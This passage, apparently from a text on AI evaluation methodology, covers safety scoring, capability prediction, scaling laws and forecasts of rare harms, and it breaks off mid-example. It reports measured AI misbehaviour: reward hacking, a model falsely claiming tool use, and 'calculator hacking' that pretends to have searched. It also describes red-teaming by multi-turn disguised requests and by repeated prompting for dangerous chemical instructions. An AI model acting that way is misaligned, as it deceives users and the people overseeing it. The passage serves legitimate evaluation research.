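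Later measures do not all follow capability in this way. In Gray Swan's results, the seven models that best avoided reward hacking came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several open-weight models did badly, which fits the idea that more capable models behave better. But Grok and Gemini, closed models from major developers, had the two highest rates of reward hacking, so the developer's choices in training may matter a good deal too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) plots models' scores on its new safety index against their scores on the company's intelligence index, so readers can look for the overlap themselves.

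Experiments give better evidence than correlations across different companies' models. If a developer tests one model before and after safety training and its capabilities barely change, a rise in its safety score is unlikely to come from greater capability. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now recommends separating tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether an intervention changed its behaviour. Only the second kind of test can support the claim that the safety work succeeded.

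### Why refusal rates mismeasure safety

The simplest safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that a safety evaluation should measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. Refusals are easy to count but only loosely related to that propensity.

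In conversations about suicide, a model's refusal rate does not measure its safety. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect refusal score but leaves a person in danger without support or a suggestion of where to find human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. A scoring rule that records only "refused" or "complied" has no category for this kind of partial answer.

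Anthropic sells access to models that answer questions, so it has a commercial reason to prefer tests that penalise refusal. But the suicide example is valid even if readers distrust the company's motives.

One remedy is to test harmless requests as well. Artificial Analysis combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its rate of answering harmless ones on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The combined score gives refusals more weight. How much more is a judgment about values, and it can decide the ranking, as these invented figures show:

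| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% weight on refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 82.5 | 90 |
| Model B | 85% | 95% | 90 | 87 |

A maker of children's toys might reasonably prefer Model A, and a security firm Model B. Messick's account explains this better than a network of correlations does, because the two buyers agree about how the models behave but disagree about which mistakes are worse. Artificial Analysis reduces the disagreement by limiting its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaving out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. That makes the score easier to defend but narrows the meaning of "safety" in the index's name.

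The index also tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. Artificial Analysis chose this setup to imitate what a motivated attacker could do, and it suits that purpose. The resulting gap between open and closed models reflects how easily people can misuse them and should not be read as a difference in what developers trained them to do.

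Single questions also miss harmful purposes that become clear only over a whole conversation. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user plans a romance scam but presents it as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent on its own. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and converse with the model under test, which fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Another model often does the grading, and it may pass a dangerous answer because the answer includes a warning. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to check such graders against human experts.

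When a test scores whole conversations, the result depends on their length. If a model had a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn, independently of the others, it would fail 2% of one-turn tests and about 33% of twenty-turn tests. A more persistent simulated user would raise the figure further. Two developers can compare their failure rates only if they used conversations of similar length and equally persistent simulated users.

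## Predicting performance on new tasks and in new models

A test whose name may not describe what it measures can still be useful if its scores predict something. People want several kinds of predictions from evaluations, and each kind needs its own evidence. A company about to use a model wants to know whether it will succeed on a task nobody has tested it on. A developer planning an expensive training run wants to know how the larger model will score before paying for it. A government drafting rules may want to know when models will reach some level of ability.

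### Rating the demands of each question

The most developed method for predicting a model's success on a particular question is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published the final version of the paper in 2026. ADeLe largely does what Voudouris and colleagues ask for, because it describes what makes a task hard without reference to which systems fail it.

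Zhou and colleagues start with 18 written rubrics, each for one demand that a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. Each rubric has a scale from 0 to "5 or more". For example, a question about a story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

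The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues later added propensities to these ratings.

Zhou and colleagues next run a model on all the questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. Most questions have several demands, so for the level-3 point on the logic curve, they keep only the level-3 logic questions on which no other demand is above 3. They fit an S-curve to the points and take the model's ability to be roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

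The 18 abilities form the model's profile. Comparing this profile with a question's ratings gives a rough forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is at level 2 and the question requires level 4. The ratings also help explain why studies disagree about whether models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from the company where some of the researchers worked, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

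To forecast more accurately, Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that its model will answer correctly. Each one is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Zhou and colleagues call their scales ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice level 2. They designed the rubrics with that aim, but nobody has tested whether the steps are equal, so the claim is open to Michell's objection. The predictions don't depend on the claim, because a decision tree uses only whether a rating is above or below some cut-off. A random forest would therefore work about equally well if the ratings gave only an order.

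### How well the ratings predict success

A good predictor has to do two things. It should give higher probabilities to the questions that the model gets right, which AUROC measures (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It should also be calibrated, meaning that the model succeeds on about 80% of the questions to which the predictor gives an 80% chance. To measure calibration, the researchers sort the predictions into bands and average the gaps:

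$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|s_b - p_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $p_b$ is the average predicted probability in the band and $s_b$ is the share of successes in the band. The result is called the expected calibration error. Both measures matter because a predictor that gave every question the model's average score could be perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing between questions.

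Zhou and colleagues tested their predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of its training. They compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question: a small Llama model trained for the purpose, and a random forest that uses the average of numerical codes for the words. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the calibration error, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the stronger ones.

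| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.81, 0.03 |
| New tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.74, 0.05 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.11 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model ranks questions as well as the demand ratings do, though its probabilities are less accurate. The ratings have a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the predictor based on word codes does worse than guessing.

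Microsoft advertises "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. That AUROC was also measured on familiar tasks, and the average on new benchmarks was 0.75.

The drop in AUROC from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was largest for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the predictor with few examples of o1 failing. That is plausible, and harder questions might fix the problem. But evaluators will often lack questions that are hard enough for the newest models, whose release is most in dispute.

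A simpler baseline in the supplement to the *Nature* version also weakens the result. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained the same kind of predictor on that one number. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. The full set of ratings beat it by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. For the largest of the four DeepSeek reasoning models, the single difficulty rating did about as well on new benchmarks as all 19 numbers (0.71 against 0.70). The detailed ratings still gave better calibration on average and, unlike a single number, can suggest *why* a model will fail.

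Another test in the supplement predicted performance using only how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy its answer is to guess. These predictions scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, so a good part of what makes benchmark results predictable has little to do with the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

### Who rates the demands

The whole method depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 0 is random rating and 1 is perfect agreement, the authors' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. This is good agreement, but outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

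The results do not seem to depend on using GPT-4o as the rater. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, the predictor did almost as well (0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks). GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on familiar tasks, so its high figure there did not come from having rated the questions itself. With a much smaller Llama model as the rater, the figures fell to 0.80 and 0.71.

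Zhou and colleagues plan a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, but any rater will have trouble judging what a question demands when hardly anyone can answer it. The current questions are also short texts with answers that a program can check, and only about 300 of them meaningfully test social understanding. Nobody has shown that the method works for an agent that spends a day on a software project.

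ADeLe also needs a model's results on the existing questions before it can predict that model's results on others, so it can't predict the scores of a model that does not exist yet.

### Why loss is easier to predict than scores

Developers forecast larger models with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to a series of smaller ones. The quantity they predict best is the training loss, the average in Pachocki's perplexity formula, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A common form is

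$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $E$ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the developer estimates from small runs. The second term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks it by the same factor. If it was 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 in three successive runs, the developer can expect about 0.51 in the next.

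Researchers have not agreed on why the loss follows a power law. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2023. Suppose that text contains a great many patterns, from common grammar to rare facts, that the $k$-th most common one turns up in proportion to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that models learn the common ones first. The loss that remains after a model has learned $n$ patterns is then proportional to

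$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

which is a power law in $n$. On this account the model may learn each pattern quite suddenly, but the loss falls smoothly because it averages over so many of them.

A benchmark score may depend on a few patterns that hardly affect the average loss, so it can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same amount of computation on different text can get different scores on the same task.

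According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the success rate on some of the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, from runs that used at most a thousandth. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task called hindsight neglect, where a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, so extrapolating from them would have given the wrong prediction.

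### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then did much better. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on small models would give no warning.

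Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. (Koyejo later co-wrote the Stanford textbook on AI measurement.) Take a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and suppose that the steps are independent. If the chance of success on each step is $p$, the chance of completing the task is $p^{20}$:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
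| --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a series of models improved steadily from 70% to 90% success on each step, they would seem to make little progress, and the first model would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. The next few points of improvement would then look like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a near miss. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps mostly turned into gradual improvement.

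The reply is that partial credit may be irrelevant to the person using the model. Someone who needs all 20 steps done gets little from 19 of them, and an attack on a computer system fails if its last step does. The jump in usefulness is real even if the scoring rule produces it. The argument about scoring rules is still useful for predicting the jump, because researchers can measure success on each step and use it to calculate success on the whole task.

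Multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts success on a whole task less well in practice than in theory. If a developer predicts 97% success per step and the true figure is 96% or 98%, success on a 20-step task is 44% or 67%. The steps also aren't independent in practice. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, or misread the instructions at the start and get everything wrong.

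In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores are especially hard to forecast because they depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. Harsh scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

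### Forecasting task scores since 2025

Researchers have since begun measuring how often forecasts of task scores work. The least encouraging result comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reanalysed existing data on the relation between training loss and task scores. Earlier studies had reported that this relation becomes a straight line after a suitable transformation. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to such a line in only 39% of cases, and found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

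*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It fits a formula that predicts benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without using the loss, and reports that scores on several popular benchmarks follow the formula. It also extends the formula to different ratios of training text to model size, and to programming tests that allow repeated attempts.

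These findings can be reconciled. A developer who keeps the training method fixed and changes only the budget removes many of the things that could alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues looked across many settings in which those things vary. A developer may therefore forecast its own next model much better than an outsider who applies a published curve to someone else's model, provided that the developer doesn't change the method.

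*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network learns from the training histories of publicly available models, and it predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its loss on individual tokens, which preserves useful detail that an overall average hides. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve, and it also worked on families of models and tasks that it had not seen in training. An average error of about two points is small enough to be useful for planning. However, the network needs the early part of a model's score history, so it can't predict performance before training starts. Its predictions also explain less than a formula does, because they come from another neural network.

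*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance with a formula that also accounts for the length of the text the model receives with each question. The formula held across a ten-thousandfold range of lengths in versions of Meta's Llama 2. Some forecasts fail because the same model can do well with a short prompt and badly with a long one, and accounting for length helps with this.

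Most of this research concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Recent gains in mathematics and programming come largely from later training and from letting models work longer on each problem, and a curve fitted to the first stage doesn't account for either. This is consistent with Pachocki's admission that nobody could easily have foreseen what GPT-4 and its successors would do at a given perplexity. Developers can forecast the next model's loss with some confidence, and its scores on familiar benchmarks with less. Nobody has shown that developers can forecast an ability they don't yet have a test for.

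### Doubling times and the choice of window

Forecasts of when models will reach a capability usually extend a trend over time. The most widely used trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

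The choice makes a large difference to a forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, is 3.7 doublings away:

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Date for a 160-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

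All three dates come from the same measurements. The long window includes more models, but if the pace changed in 2024, its trend averages a slow period with a fast one and fits neither. The short window fits recent models better, but it includes fewer of them, and analysts chose its starting date after seeing that progress had sped up. A few unusually good models in a row would affect the short window's trend in the same way as a lasting change.

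The best check is to compare an old forecast with what happened. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months and gave the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a horizon of about one hour. That trend implied a little over three hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR had also noted in 2025 that the doubling time since 2024 might be nearer four months, which would have implied about eight hours. The shorter window therefore gave the closer estimate, although one model with an uncertain horizon is weak evidence for preferring it in future. A 160-hour task is far longer than any in METR's current suite, so METR could not confirm such a horizon on any of these dates without new tasks.

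### How expert forecasts turned out

Experts forecasting by judgement have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, generalists with strong records of predicting world events. Its 2025 review covered four questions about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists at 8.6%. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

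The four surprises in the same direction are not independent errors, so they are less damning than they look. All of the questions depended on how fast language models would improve between 2022 and 2025, and anyone who misjudged that would have missed most of them. The specialists did better, which suggests that knowledge of the field helped, but not enough to prevent the errors.

Many forecasters have corrected for past underestimates by expecting faster progress, but some may now overcorrect by choosing the steepest recent trend. They will overestimate progress if the speed-up after 2024 came from a change that developers can make only once, such as the introduction of reasoning models.

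### Whether a trend is a law

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper warned against confusing trends with laws. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and continues only as long as the conditions behind it do. For example, a population may grow for centuries and then shrink within a decade without violating any scientific law.

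The scaling law for training loss has some features of a law in Popper's sense. A developer can choose an amount of computation, predict the loss, then run the experiment. Other developers can repeat the experiment, and the relation has held over many orders of magnitude. But the constants depend on the architecture and the training text, and no accepted theory gives their values. The scaling law is closer to an engineer's rule for the strength of a particular alloy than to a law of physics. Engineers find such rules very useful within the range where they have been tested.

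METR's doubling time describes a trend over time, but models improve because developers spend more on computation and find better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon depends on computation alone, as $H = aC^{k}$, and that computation doubles every $T$ months. The horizon then doubles every $T/k$ months. If a shortage of chips or money doubled $T$, the horizon's doubling time would also double, even though the relation between computation and ability had not changed. Someone looking only at dates would see the trend break but could not explain it.

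A forecaster can partly deal with this by predicting the inputs separately, such as how much computation developers will buy and how much more efficiently they will use it, but these are still forecasts about what people will do. If a government delayed a training run or a company paused one, that would change the date without refuting the scaling law.

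## Predicting behaviour and harm after release

A developer could forecast a model's benchmark scores perfectly and still not know how often the model will lie to users or help them plan crimes after release. Most safety tests can't measure this either, because testers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, and the failure rate on those prompts has no fixed relation to the rate in ordinary conversations. This is a problem of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for users, tasks and settings other than those tested.

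### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, announced that the company had begun using a more direct method alongside its other checks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method and test it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

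1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies that match it. The share of matching replies is the forecast.
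5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The conversation openings come from real users, so they cover ordinary uses that a test writer would not think of and contain fewer signs of a test. In the main test, on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, including hate, help with violent crime, and false claims about having used a tool. Copies of GPT-5 Thinking read the conversation but grade only the last reply. For categories such as lying about tools, they also see the tested model's private reasoning. A few of the results, given as cases per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the forecasts were.

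| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second row is a real success, because lying about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The worst failure is in the last row, where the forecast for calculator hacking (using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something) was too low by a factor of 21.

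Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will correlate well. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

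The evidence is better for predicting the direction of change. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed, so the test could not show any change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27. Developers also don't know before release which rates will change a lot.

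### How much the forecasts added

Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test in advance, which was whether the simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It did not. They scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of replies and $K$ is the number that misbehaved. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast ($p = 0.66$ for the hypothesis that it would be better).

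This scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Excluding just the fabricated facts category would give the simulation the better average, while an error about extremism hardly affects the average. The null result therefore doesn't show that the method is useless, and a good result would not have shown that it forecasts the rare and serious categories well. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which partly explains the null result, because predicting "no change" was already close to correct for those categories. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

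The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final results use the second set, with two errors corrected after the team had seen the outcomes. The first set, the only one made before release, did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption ($p = 0.64$) or the hard prompts ($p = 0.13$). The corrected second set did beat the hard prompts ($p = 0.047$), but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory. Their unusual openness makes the study much easier to judge.

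To find the source of the errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation of ChatGPT would have reproduced the actual rates in this test. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the product rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main difference, but it has not yet shown that the next set of forecasts is better.

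The forecasts also cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The study used conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and all use through the programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. Much of the work that models do on their own for hours falls into these excluded categories. A separate experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with another model simulating the tools. When that model had enough context, such as a copy of the code, a GPT-5.4 judge did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging evidence that the simulations are realistic, but the study does not compare forecasts based on them with outcomes after a release.

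OpenAI designed the method, built the graders, ran the models and holds the data, so outsiders cannot check the results. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general tension for deployed AI, because the company that runs a system often has the only complete records of its use and also has an interest in what those records show. They think the company's own evaluations can still be valid if it is open about its definitions and methods.

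Outsiders can run a rougher version on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. A separate post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that 95% of WildChat estimates fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use these estimates to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to check whether a company had halved a problem's rate.

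### What a clean test says about rare failures

The simulation is suited to misbehaviour that happens at least a few times in 100,000 replies. The harms that worry regulators most are much rarer, and a test of any practical size often contains none of them.

Suppose a model has the same small chance $p$ of failing in every trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time solves

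$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. After 10,000 the limit is 0.03%, and after a million it is 3 in a million.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of a million conversations contains at least one is

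$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

So about nine times out of ten, the developer would see no failures in the test. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 30 times the true rate. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one such failure, the developer would need to test about 30 million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one failure in 10 million, a billion conversations would contain about 100 failures.

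Evaluators still have to recognise a failure when it appears in the test. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, a million conversations will produce about ten false alarms, and someone has to find the one real catastrophe among them. For this reason, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 had a much higher detection limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They found none, so under that assumption and a limit on how many new types there could be, they could rule out new types that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

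The rule of three also fails if trials are not independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one prompt may all succeed or all fail for the same reason, so the tester may learn little more from them than from a single trial. The limit applies only to the kind of conversation tested, so a million conversations about homework and recipes without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in conversations with people trying to make weapons.

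Real use eventually provides more trials than any test, but measuring failures after release is also difficult. Lin and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. American regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes even if its cars are safer, so crash counts need a denominator, such as miles driven. Severe crashes are also so rare that comparing their rates takes hundreds of millions of miles. One study of Waymo's driverless cars had a good denominator of 7.14 million miles. Even if nobody had died in those miles, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the death rate was below about 42 per 100 million miles, while the rate for American drivers is a little over one.

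### Forecasting from near misses

A test in which a model never fails can still show how close it came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if the user sent the same request a thousand times. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the share of replies to it that show the bad behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts usually rises as the set gets larger, and they found that this increase is regular enough to forecast.

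Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that for high scores the share of prompts above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

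They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In practice, this means that $-\log p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Number of prompts | $-\log p$ for the worst prompt | Chance that one reply is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (tested) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 5 | 0.7% |
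| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

If a tester had sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once, the worst of them would probably not have produced a harmful reply. The forecast is that among 100,000 prompts, at least one will produce a harmful reply more than a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still very useful to a developer whose tests would otherwise show no harmful responses.

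The forecast assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who learn what works and adapt. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so one or two unusual prompts can tilt it. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones spans six. Most of their checks also measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring whether a reply contained usable instructions would have required far more resources.

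Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration. A reply that is 100 times as likely from the altered version as from the original counts as one hundredth of a reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that for most prompts in a standard set of harmful requests, 1,000 such samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. However, 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm an estimate of one in a million, so this check is weakest for the rarest replies.

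Williams and colleagues suggest adding similar techniques to deployment simulation, but they admit that none of these techniques would help with a failure that old conversations can't trigger, such as one that depends on a tool the previous model did not have.

### When two sound studies do not join up

Developers rarely have one study that leads all the way from a test to a harm, so they put several together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this step can fail even if every study is sound. He writes the principle as

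$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Good evidence for each of two inferences does not amount to good evidence for the inference that chains them together. Reynolds starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations always fit rival generalisations, but he focuses on how studies are linked.

In his first example, a model in one study answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos written by a research product that uses the model. The reviewed memos could still be unreliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the product fails to find an important court ruling in 20% of cases, a fifth of the finished memos are seriously defective, even though both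 results are correct.

Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve real documents. But Reynolds cites an independent study that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two of these tools.

To catch such gaps, he proposes comparing the end of one study with the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Each mismatch needs its own evidence. In the legal example, the object changes from a model to a product, and the outcome changes from correct answers to invented citations.

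Studies can also match in all five respects and still not combine. Suppose one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another, on the same systems and requests, shows that reviewers catch 90% of defects. With invented numbers for two systems:

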